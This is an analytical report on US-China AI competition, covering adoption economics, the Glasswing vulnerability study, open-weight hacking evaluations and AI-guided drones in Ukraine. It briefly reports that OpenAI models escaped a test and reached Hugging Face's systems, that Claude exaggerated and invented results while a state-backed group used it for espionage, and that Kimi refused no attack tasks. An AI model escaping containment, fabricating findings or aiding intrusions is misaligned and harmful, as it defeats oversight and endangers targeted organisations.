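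The country with the best models may grow more slowly than one whose businesses use AI for more of their work. As a rough rule, the gain to the whole economy is the share of work done with AI multiplied by the improvement in that work. In a hypothetical example, if the leader's model raises output by 20% and businesses use it for a tenth of their work, the economy gains 2%. If a follower's model raises output by only 15% but businesses use it for a fifth of their work, its economy gains 3%. To match the follower's gain, the leader would need a model that raises output by 30%, twice as much as the follower's model does.

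### Why Ding puts adoption ahead of invention

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues against an older theory about "leading sectors". In that theory, a major invention creates a few new, fast-growing industries, and the country that invents first dominates them, earns monopoly-like profits and eventually overtakes its rivals. The usual example is Germany, whose firms led the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century. A government that accepts this theory will fund research, train elite scientists and try to stop its best inventions from leaking abroad.

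Ding thinks the theory fails for general-purpose technologies. Several advanced countries usually compete closely over the basic breakthroughs, so being first does not give any of them a lasting lead. A technology such as the computer also adds little to national output while only a few industries use it. Countries pull ahead when ordinary businesses in every sector learn to use it, which takes decades. In an interview with Kuo (2025), *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, Ding said that leadership depends on the links between countries' "Silicon Valleys and their Iowa Cities".

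Engineers matter in this theory because someone has to fit the technology to each business's own machines, records and routines. Ding therefore cares more about how many people have adequate skills than about how good the best are. For AI, he told the Swiss bank UBS in 2026, the baseline is a developer who can take an open model, train it further on an industry's data and show how one company could use it. He calls the schools and training systems that produce such people "skill infrastructure". Before the First World War, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States spread basic chemical processes across far more industries.

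### How Japan led in electronics and still fell behind

Ding tests the two theories on Japan's challenge to the United States in the 1980s and 1990s. Japanese firms dominated important new sectors such as consumer electronics, so the leading-sector theory predicts that Japan should have become the leading economy. It came fairly close. In the early 1990s its output per person peaked at around 85% of the American level, and its total output reached 71%, but Japan then fell back.

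Ding argues that American businesses adopted computers faster and in more sectors, which made the productivity boom of the 1990s possible. In Japan, computers did not change service industries enough to raise productivity across the economy. The United States could also recruit software engineers from around the world, while Japan relied mostly on its own. Ding also compared software engineering education with computer use across a wider group of countries to check whether the pattern holds beyond the great powers.

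In the review roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), David Kang argues for a simpler explanation, that Japan had too few people to match the American economy and too little political will to reform its own. By his figures, Japan's economy grew by only 0.97% a year between 1990 and 2019. Ding replies that Japan had about half the American population, not a third as Kang suggests, and that an economy 71% as large as America's was a real challenger. Ding's reply answers Kang's point about population better than his point about politics. A country that avoids reform may adopt computers slowly and also grow slowly for other reasons, and it is hard to separate the effect of slow adoption from those other causes with only one case.

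Daniel Drezner's more serious objection is that the theory works only in hindsight. Nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose, so a government cannot know which ones to spread. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen add that Ding does not specify which kinds of training work. Without that, he risks calling a country's training system good because adoption succeeded there.

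Ding concedes that the form of training has changed, from evening lectures for mechanics in the first industrial revolution to computer science degrees in the third, but argues that its purpose is still to give many people the engineering knowledge that a technology needs. He also says researchers can estimate early how general a technology is by counting the different classes of patent that mention it. The patent method reasonably answers Drezner, but Wei and Solingen's point still stands, because researchers cannot measure a purpose before the results are in. AI will at least be a fair test, since Ding has publicly predicted that the United States will lead in adopting it.

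Ding also limits the scope of his theory. In his testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) said that an emphasis on invention may be right for military power. A new way of breaking into networks can matter within weeks, whatever happens to productivity.

### Is China still behind in adoption?

Ding told the senators that China had a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it was much better at innovating than at spreading innovations through its economy. He sorted the indicators in a widely used international index from 2020 into those that measure innovation and those that measure the ability to spread it. China's average world rank was 13.8 for innovation, close to America's 11.9, but 47.2 for spreading innovations, against 26.9 for the United States. In 2018 more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing,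 over twice the Chinese rate. Only 29 Chinese universities employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference in 2020 or 2021, compared with 159 in the United States.

Most of these figures are now six to nine years old, and some are indirect, since a university can train good engineers without publishing at a leading conference. But Ding has not withdrawn the finding. He told UBS in 2026 that the United States had "a much larger margin to fail" and that it would be very surprising if China led in adoption. He cited China's low use of cloud computing, its many businesses without digital records, and Chinese companies' reluctance to pay for language models. The Wire China (2026) also found early in the year that adoption was significantly lower in China than in the United States.

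Ding has had to revise his view of Chinese models more. In 2023 he said they trailed American ones by years, not months, but recent estimates put the lag at four to eight months. He now accepts that China has exceptional companies at the frontier. This is consistent with his main finding, because China's deficit has grown if its models have improved faster than its businesses' use of them.

Surveys that cover both the United States and China disagree about which is ahead. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares three of them. The newsletter China Innovation Watch (2026) gives figures from China's official survey of internet users.

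| Survey | Who uses AI | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations in Greater China and North America | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | People of working age | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| China Innovation Watch, December 2025 | People using generative AI | 42.8% | 54.6% |

The two estimates for Chinese individuals are a month apart, yet one is nearly three times the other. Both put the United States ahead by about 11 or 12 percentage points, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. The company surveys are harder to interpret because a firm counts as a user whether it has one chatbot account or has rebuilt its business around AI. Ding considers such surveys close to meaningless and would rather count the tokens each sector uses and the AI engineers it hires.

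China's lead is clearest in factories. By CSIS's figures, it had more than two million industrial robots in 2024, over five times as many as the United States. China also has about four times the population, so it has only slightly more robots per person, and many robots repeat fixed movements without any AI. But in a long war, a country's total production matters more than its production per person, and robots help to build ships and missiles more directly than chatbots do. According to D3, a Harvard research institute, the city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring it into the local car industry. If Chinese AI is going mainly into factories, surveys of AI use in offices will underestimate its value to the military.

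### What AI Plus has achieved

In August 2025 Beijing announced AI Plus, a plan to build AI into six sectors. Singer explains in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that the plan aims for an industrial revolution within a decade, faster than China's adoption of the internet and with a larger economic effect. The central government sets the goals, and local governments compete to meet them.

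The most impressive result so far is that the share of Chinese industry using AI rose from 9.6% to 47.5% in a single year, according to China Innovation Watch. China's planning agency cites these figures from the research firm IDC. Such a rapid rise is much more likely to reflect trials and first purchases than rebuilt factories. The year probably also began before AI Plus did, so the plan probably doesn't account for the whole rise. Neither percentage measures the factories' output or production costs.

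Singer thinks the plan could fail because investors and local governments are short of money, or because cities waste money by all backing the same industries. Success could also cause trouble. If AI replaces jobs faster than the economy creates them, graduates may be the first to suffer, and the Communist Party fears unrest among the young. The plan itself calls for assessments of the risk to employment. An American government faces similar pressures, but the Party has staked more on controlling them, and it might slow the adoption of AI to keep order.

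### What American businesses report

A quarter of American businesses now use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is up from 19.8% in early May, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The rate is above 60% in computing and publishing firms, but in May it was only about 14% in shops.

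Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because the U.S. Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask businesses whether they had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks, and it now asks whether they used it in "any of its business functions" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Among companies with at least 250 employees, the rate rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by February, and much of that jump must come from the new wording. The later rise to 40.7% in October is a fairer measure of growth. On 19 October, the bureau began calling AI "Super Intelligence" in the survey because of an executive order. The October figure probably reflects this third wording, though the question does mention the old name.

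Other surveys give much higher figures. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the Census survey with two others, and TechInformed reports the results of those two. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) covers McKinsey's survey and an index by the payments company Ramp.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, latest | Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 25% |
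| Census Bureau, winter 2025–26 | The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Survey of workers, November 2025 | People who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | Businesses in its payment data that paid for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Survey of executives, November 2025 | Share of workers whose firms have adopted AI | 78% |
| McKinsey, May and June 2026 | People in 97 countries whose organisations regularly use AI | Nearly 90% |

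The estimates differ partly because the surveys count different things. Large firms use AI more, so weighting by employees raises the rate, and more than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. But the 32% and 78% estimates both measure the share of workers at firms that use AI, at about the same time. The Federal Reserve suggests that people may not know what their colleagues do, may not count minor uses, or may want to appear up to date. With so much uncertainty about adoption in one country, nobody can say precisely how far it is ahead of another.

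Far fewer companies report that AI has made them more productive. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or nearly half a percentage point a year, which is about the advantage in the 20-year example. Even if they are right, the real advantage will be smaller because rivals will also gain from AI.

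### Why the gains arrive late

One reason is that people still use AI for very little of their work. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if it doubled what they got done in that time, their output over a 40-hour week would rise by less than 4%.

Larger gains require a business to change how it works, as factories did when they gave each machine its own electric motor. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% of firms using AI use it to help people with existing tasks, often three or fewer. Firms that use AI more broadly perform better, perhaps because AI helps them or because well-run firms find it easier to adopt. Redesigning work also requires data and skills. For example, a model can predict when a machine will fail only if the repair records are digital, and someone has to connect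 it to those records and check its predictions.

Regulation can also slow adoption, sometimes for good reasons. Ding compares AI with nuclear power, where fear of accidents held back a useful technology for decades, and argues that more careful early rules might eventually have led to wider use. One well-publicised AI disaster could slow the adoption of AI in a similar way.

Some work will stay slow however good the model is. Suppose a missile part takes 12 weeks to make, one for design and 11 for casting, machining and testing. A model that does the design in an hour saves only a week. To save more, the manufacturer needs faster machines or shorter tests.

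Such delays are normal. The economist Robert Solow said in 1987 that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the productivity boom came in the following decade. For now, the largest measurable effect of AI on the American economy is the spending on building it. Lichtenberg reports that annual investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of national output.

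Slow adoption can outweigh a short lead in models, as it can with armed forces. If businesses take ten years to make full use of AI, a country that adopts it 10% more slowly than its rival loses a year, which is twice what it gains from a six-month head start.

### When American firms use Chinese models

American businesses can also adopt AI without using American models. Airbnb relies on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, according to CSIS. The November report by the Republican chairmen of two House committees also names DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record. Companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The productivity gain goes to the United States, so part of its strength in AI adoption depends on Chinese research.

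China gets little or no money from a free download of one of its models, but it gains in other ways. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress, describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Developers had published more than 100,000 variants of Qwen by March. Meanwhile, American AI companies lose customers who would have helped to pay for their next models.

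The House chairmen call this reliance a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want the government to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open-weight models. The risk depends on how a company uses a model. A company that runs the weights on its own servers need not send any data to China, but the model could still give it code with hidden weaknesses, and a backdoor may be hard to detect. These dangers are a strong reason to keep such a model away from a power grid, but a much weaker reason to keep it from answering questions about holiday rentals.

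American companies' dependence on Chinese models is also a problem, because Beijing could stop the supply of new ones. Chinese developers at a Shanghai conference in the summer said the government had not pressed them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). But there were public reports that it was considering restricting exports of the most advanced ones. If it did, American companies could switch to American models, which would cost more but would hardly be a disaster.

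### Could the leader's economy still pull away?

The best argument that leading in models matters economically is that companies with the strongest models attract paying customers, and the revenue helps buy computing power for the next model. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years. On average, each of the four American companies plans to spend about nine times as much a year as Alibaba.

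Customers in the United States also have more reason to buy AI. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, Guo and Xu (2026) argue that high American wages make automation worthwhile, while China suffers from weak demand and falling prices. They estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%. Their claim that no industrial revolution has started outside democratic capitalism goes too far, since imperial Germany was among the leaders of the second. Their argument about demand is stronger and fits Ding's observation that Chinese firms are unwilling to pay for models.

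However, much of the American spending comes from the profits of older businesses and from investors who expect large returns later. Ding thinks many of the biggest data centres may not pay for themselves soon. If investors lose patience, or cheap Chinese models force prices down, American companies will have less money for the next generation, though the existing data centres would still provide computing power.

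AI agents could also undermine Ding's theory, which depends on engineers being scarce, because people have to fit the technology to each business. If agents can take over much of that work, a country needs fewer trained engineers and more computing power. This would help the United States as long as its agents were clearly better and it had more chips to run them. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be unique for this reason. Some researchers go further and expect explosive growth.

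The latest Census rate of AI use among businesses is 2.3 percentage points higher than they had predicted six months earlier. But growth in AI use has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees. These businesses can rarely afford an engineer, so they should gain the most from agents that do an engineer's work. The slowdown suggests that agents are not yet removing the shortage of skills.

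## Has early access to the best models improved cyber security?

A better AI model can take years to change a factory or an army, but it can search software for flaws on its first day. A lead of a few months is therefore most likely to matter in cyber security. The evidence there is also unusually good, because in the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to some companies and no one else. Those companies found and fixed far more flaws than before. It is less clear that this made attacks harder.

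### Who received Mythos Preview

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its maker did not intend, such as reading private files or taking over a computer. Attackers and defenders search for the same mistakes. If the maker finds one first, it can send its customers a fix before anyone uses the mistake against them. This search used to take skilled people weeks, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview can do much of it with little help. The ability came with better reasoning about code, though Anthropic did not train the model for this purpose.

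Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start. Twelve organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself, used the model to search their own software and open-source programs that many others rely on. Many of these organisations had already had the model for several weeks. More than 40 others, which Anthropic did not name, also received access. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would follow. Chinese and Russian companies could not join because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models.

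By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The figure comes from the company that sells the model, and it is the number of vulnerabilities found, not the number fixed.

### How Mosk measured the effect

Public records allow a more independent test. When a company or researcher discloses a vulnerability, an international catalogue normally lists it with the date, the product and often the finder's name. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, collected every entry from January 2024 to October 2026 and added flaws found only in China's national database, for a total of about 177,000. Two other catalogues record which flaws attackers have used.

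Mosk compares the change in disclosures at 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) with the change at firms that lacked the model. This removes any rise that both groups shared for other reasons, such as better AI tools in general, and leaves the change specific to the Glasswing firms.

The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small makers of routers. None of them ever had access, so Mosk can follow both groups for six months after the launch. Adding nine Russian firms changes almost nothing, because they published only ten vulnerabilities in the period. Mosk also uses 26 large firms from outside China, including security companies, chip makers and banks, which resemble the Glasswing firms more closely. This comparison stops at the end of May because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing and gained access in June, and Anthropic did not publish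 the new members' names.

| Outcome at the Glasswing firms | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| Share that attackers exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points from 1.6%, possibly by chance |
| Share that attackers exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points from 1.7%, possibly by chance | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
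| Share already under attack when disclosed | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |
| Number that attackers exploited | Too few Chinese cases to compare | No clear change |

### More flaws found, and fixed just as fast

Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm disclosed 29 vulnerabilities a month, and the 120% rise added about 36. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which would let an attacker do more damage than most, rose by about 150%. The model also found harder flaws as well as easy ones. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may open a file, rose about as much as disclosures of flaws that a crash reveals.

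Timing may explain much of the difference between the two estimates of the rise, 120% and 40%. Measured against Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures were about 27% above their February level in the month they got access and 68% above it the month after. They rose further over the summer, so a comparison that ends in May includes only the start of the increase.

The comparison with Chinese firms has a different weakness. Those firms relied on domestic models well behind the American ones, so the 120% figure measures the value of Mythos over Chinese tools rather than over the next-best American model. However, Mosk checked whether Anthropic's ordinary models could explain the rise and still found an effect from Mythos.

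Anthropic also chose the participants, which included some of the world's largest software makers, with large security teams. A small company with the same model might find many flaws but have nobody to fix them. Disclosure rules also differ. A Chinese vendor must report a flaw in its products to a government ministry within two days, and researchers may not share the details with foreign organisations other than the vendor. A constant difference like this does not distort Mosk's result, because his method compares changes. A sudden tightening of the Chinese rules in April would have distorted it, but Mosk found no sign of one. When he tested a false launch date one year earlier, the apparent effect was close to zero.

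The extra disclosures seem to be new discoveries rather than a backlog of old reports. A vendor usually reserves a catalogue number when it confirms a flaw and publishes the entry later. At the Glasswing firms, the typical wait between these steps fell from 75 days to 22, whereas publishing a backlog would have raised it. The number of flaws found by the firms' own teams rose from about four a month at each firm to 32. The exact month of each disclosure is less informative because Anthropic at first required its partners to keep their findings confidential and only later let them publish, as ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports.

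Mosk found that the Glasswing firms took no longer than before to fix flaws reported to them by a separate programme, the Zero Day Initiative, though more discoveries could have overwhelmed the engineers who write the fixes. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Distributors of the free operating system Linux, who pass many of these fixes on to users, still typically did so within a day.

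However, these figures cover only flaws that firms have already fixed and published. Mosk's 13 firms disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month, compared with the 10,000 serious flaws in Anthropic's count. If only half of those 10,000 were in the 13 firms' software, publishing them at that rate would take nearly 11 months. The true backlog could be smaller, because firms may fix some flaws without publishing them. But Anthropic reports that checking, disclosing and patching flaws now limit progress, whereas finding flaws used to limit it.

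Some of the benefit may have reached companies without the model. Many large firms pay outside researchers for flaws they find, and these researchers had no access to Mythos. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers who had never worked on it. They also reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch. If the rest of the decline is real, these researchers moved to software that the model had not yet searched.

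### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

The most dangerous vulnerabilities are zero-days, which attackers exploit before the maker has a fix. Mosk counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers were already using it when it became public. By this measure, the probability that a Glasswing firm's vulnerability was a zero-day fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and by about 60% relative to the large non-Chinese firms.

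Of the flaws the 13 firms disclosed each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months, both before and after the launch. If the firms' combined disclosures rise from 377 a month to 845, in line with the 120% estimate, the exploited share falls from 1.7% to 0.8% even though attackers exploit just as many flaws.

Mosk therefore finds that attackers were not using the additional flaws. This is still good news, because publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, and many customers are slow to install fixes. The number of Glasswing flaws with publicly available attack code rose by about two thirds, without a matching rise in attacks. The numbers are large enough to rule out a doubling of attacks on the Glasswing firms' products, but too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

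The comparison with Chinese firms rests on especially little data. Attackers exploited only eight of those firms' vulnerabilities within three months, compared with 59 at the Glasswing firms. Attacks on Chinese products, many of them on routers and cameras, also come to light later, typically about 175 days after disclosure. Mosk calls the fall in exploitation suggestive rather than established, which seems right.

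Six months is also too short to tell whether defenders are finding flaws before attackers do. Attackers had developed most of the zero-days they used in the summer of 2026 before Mythos Preview was available. If the model is helping defenders fix flaws before attackers can use them, the number of zero-days in Glasswing products, now about four a month, should fall during 2027. If it stays at four, early access will have produced thousands of fixes without doing much to hinder the most capable attackers. Even a fall would not prove that customers are safer, because Mosk can see when vendors release fixes but not when customers install them.

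### How quickly did Chinese models catch up?

Defenders keep their head start until attackers have a similar model that nobody can take away. In July 2026 that still looked some way off. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model, on 41 real flaws in a component of Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Unlike those models, K3 never gained full control of its target. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest models did so six and seven times.

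The gap was probably smaller for a real attacker than in these tests. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public versions refuse or block much of this work. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. An attacker might well prefer a weaker model that does not refuse. However, the simulated network had no defenders or alarms, so completing the test was easier than breaking into a well-run company.

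By December an open-weight model had matched a restricted American one. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's newer model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. On one network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A difference that small could easily be chance. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

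Moonshot had said it cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Either the cut achieved little, or the model would have been even better at hacking without it. In both cases, a developer's promise to hold back hacking skills is a poor guide to what its model can do.

K3.1 Pro came out in October and its weights followed in November, four to five months after Mythos 5. That fits the lag of four to seven months in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which describes it as preparation time for defenders. But the leading models had improved in the meantime. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a harder network, with better security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke through it in every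 completed run, and neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 managed it.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a browser component, July | Kimi K3: 32% | Leading American models: 76.2% |
| Small, weakly defended network, July | Kimi K3: 1 attempt in 10 | Strongest models: 6 or 7 in 10 |
| Better-defended network, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 in 10 | Claude Mythos 5: 2 in 10 |
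| Hardest network, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro: none | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 in 12 |

Followers have therefore not fallen further behind in months, but the leaders' newest models can do things that theirs cannot. Gan's model of copying would predict this when the leader speeds up. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on cyber defence, expects open models to reach the level of the OpenAI models during 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The agency also warns that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Nobody was watching the simulated network, and a setup mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended.

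### What attackers have done with AI

The first large espionage campaign to rely on AI used an American model, Claude. In 2025 a Chinese state-backed group used it to attack about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, but got into only a few. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, so the hackers had to check its work.

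The UK's NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency links the rise to ready-made attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. One of these tools was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using it. On 5 December the FBI added that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (Newsweek, 2026).

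Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least seven times the spring's daily rate. People think many of these breaches involved AI, but the regulator counts breaches of every kind, so its figures don't show how much of the increase AI caused.

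These reports are consistent with Mosk's results, because the attackers mostly used weaknesses that were already known, while Glasswing firms search for flaws that nobody knows about yet. The NCSC found that the autumn's attackers exploited nothing new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. A company that left an old system exposed, or never installed last year's fixes, gained nothing from Microsoft finding 30 more flaws this month. The attacks were also easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier.

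The number of fixes has also created more work for organisations that are already behind on installing them. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, pointed out in November that large vendors now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. But each published fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs, so more fixes leave organisations that are slow to install them with more known weaknesses.

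David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Mosk's evidence suggests the opposite for companies that write software, but Chismon is probably right about the much larger number of organisations that only use software.

### Who gets the head start?

Early access has given large software makers a head start of about five months with each model. Anthropic's researchers found abilities like those of Mythos Preview in a Chinese open-weight model five months after Glasswing began, and Kimi K3.1 Pro took four to five months to match Mythos 5. Five months is long enough for a company that runs its own servers to find a flaw and repair it everywhere, but too short for the Glasswing firms to clear their backlog if that takes anything like 11 months. Hiring engineers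 to check and repair flaws might now improve security more than an extra month of exclusive access would.

Defenders can also renew their head start with each new model. If American developers keep giving them first access, they will always have a better tool for finding flaws than anyone who depends on open weights. They will have to keep searching, though, because a stronger model finds flaws that its predecessor missed in the same code, and a pause of a few months would let attackers catch up.

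For the United States as a country, the advantage is less direct. When Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, customers in China get the fix too. Chinese-made software does not get the same attention, and Mosk compares Anthropic's terms to an export control because they exclude Chinese and Russian firms. That exclusion may not matter for long, because Chinese companies have been able to search their own code since November with a model about as good as Mythos 5. If the number of flaws they disclose doubles in the first half of 2027, the gap in software security will have lasted only slightly longer than the gap in models.

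Allied governments have partial access to the best models. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in June that British government teams were using AI to find vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. The American export directive of the same month showed how suddenly such access can end. Open-weight models offer some protection against losing it. When OpenAI's models got out of a test in July and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend them off.

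Organisations with old equipment and few technical staff are least able to benefit from the head start. A local hospital cannot search the code of the machines it buys, and it may be unable to shut one down to install a fix. The NCSC wants organisations to install fixes for internet-connected systems within hours. If they cannot scan, patch or monitor such a system, the NCSC advises them to replace it or take it offline, and to assume until then that someone may already have broken in.

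## What do weaker states and armed groups gain?

Weaker states and armed groups cannot train frontier models, and few have the engineers to search their own software for flaws. They can still gain from AI if it helps cheap weapons hit their targets. Paul Scharre argues in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that cheap drones and commercial AI are already shrinking America's military edge. The wars in Ukraine and Iran support his claim about cheap weapons much more than his claim about AI, which has helped Ukraine somewhat and had no clear part in the damage Iran did.

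### Scharre's argument

Scharre points out that almost anyone can get cheap drones. Small ones use technology developed for hobbyists, and the Chinese company DJI dominates that market. Iran developed the Shahed, a larger drone that flies into its target and explodes. Iran supplied thousands of drones to Russia, which has since built tens of thousands more from Iranian designs.

The United States could build drones in huge numbers but does not. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000. Scharre blames decades of building small numbers of very capable, expensive weapons, as well as the Pentagon's slow procurement. The Pentagon also avoids relying on Chinese suppliers, so it pays far more for American-made drones, many of which still contain Chinese components.

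Scharre expects AI to further reduce the American military advantage. Because models spread within months, he thinks every military and armed group will soon have tools like those that helped American staff choose targets in Iran. He expects the advantage to go to whoever adopts them first. If the United States fails to adapt, he expects it to be more closely matched, but he does not predict that weak states will defeat it.

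Scharre's case is stronger for drones than for AI. An armed group can download a model's weights, but it may not have the hardware to run the best models, and it has no satellites or intercepted messages to supply them with data. Scharre himself compares computing power to factories in the industrial age and expects it to determine how powerful a country is in AI. If he is right, cheap drones could help poor countries while AI helps rich ones.

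### What AI adds to a drone in Ukraine

The most common Ukrainian attack drone is a small quadcopter that a pilot steers using a camera on its front. Russian jammers often cut the radio link just before the drone reaches its target. Ukrainian companies sell a module, smaller than a bar of soap, that steers the drone through the last part of the flight without a radio link. The pilot chooses the target, and the module's software follows it in the camera image.

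This kind of guidance raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A unit can then destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The estimate comes from interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the modules. A drone counts as reaching its target if it lands within a "reasonable radius", so it may strike a tank without damaging anything vital.

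The gain depends heavily on the pilot's skill. Frontline operators told CSIS that most small-drone missions succeed 10–15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time. If a drone costs $500, a new pilot with a 15% success rate spends about $3,300 on drones for each hit. Adding a $300 module that raises the success rate to 75% cuts the cost per hit to about $1,070. An expert with a 40% success rate spends $1,250 per hit without the module, so adding it saves only about 15%. The module is most valuable to a force with few experienced pilots, particularly since soldiers can learn to use such systems in a day or less.

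AI does not explain most of what drones did in the first three years of the war in Ukraine. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale in June 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). One Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said that the cameras on small drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away, although CSIS had reported an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat. One Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

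Both armies turned to a simpler answer to jamming, connecting drones to their pilots with long fibre-optic cables that radio interference cannot affect. Armies have used wire-guided weapons for decades, and the cables solved much of the problem AI guidance was meant to solve.

AI has become more important since then. In June 2026 Scharre wrote that many Ukrainian drones steered themselves for the last few hundred metres, though he gave no number. AI probably matters more in long-range drones, which no cable can guide. Some of Ukraine's can fly 600 miles without satellite navigation by comparing camera images with stored satellite images. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day and wants to make 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

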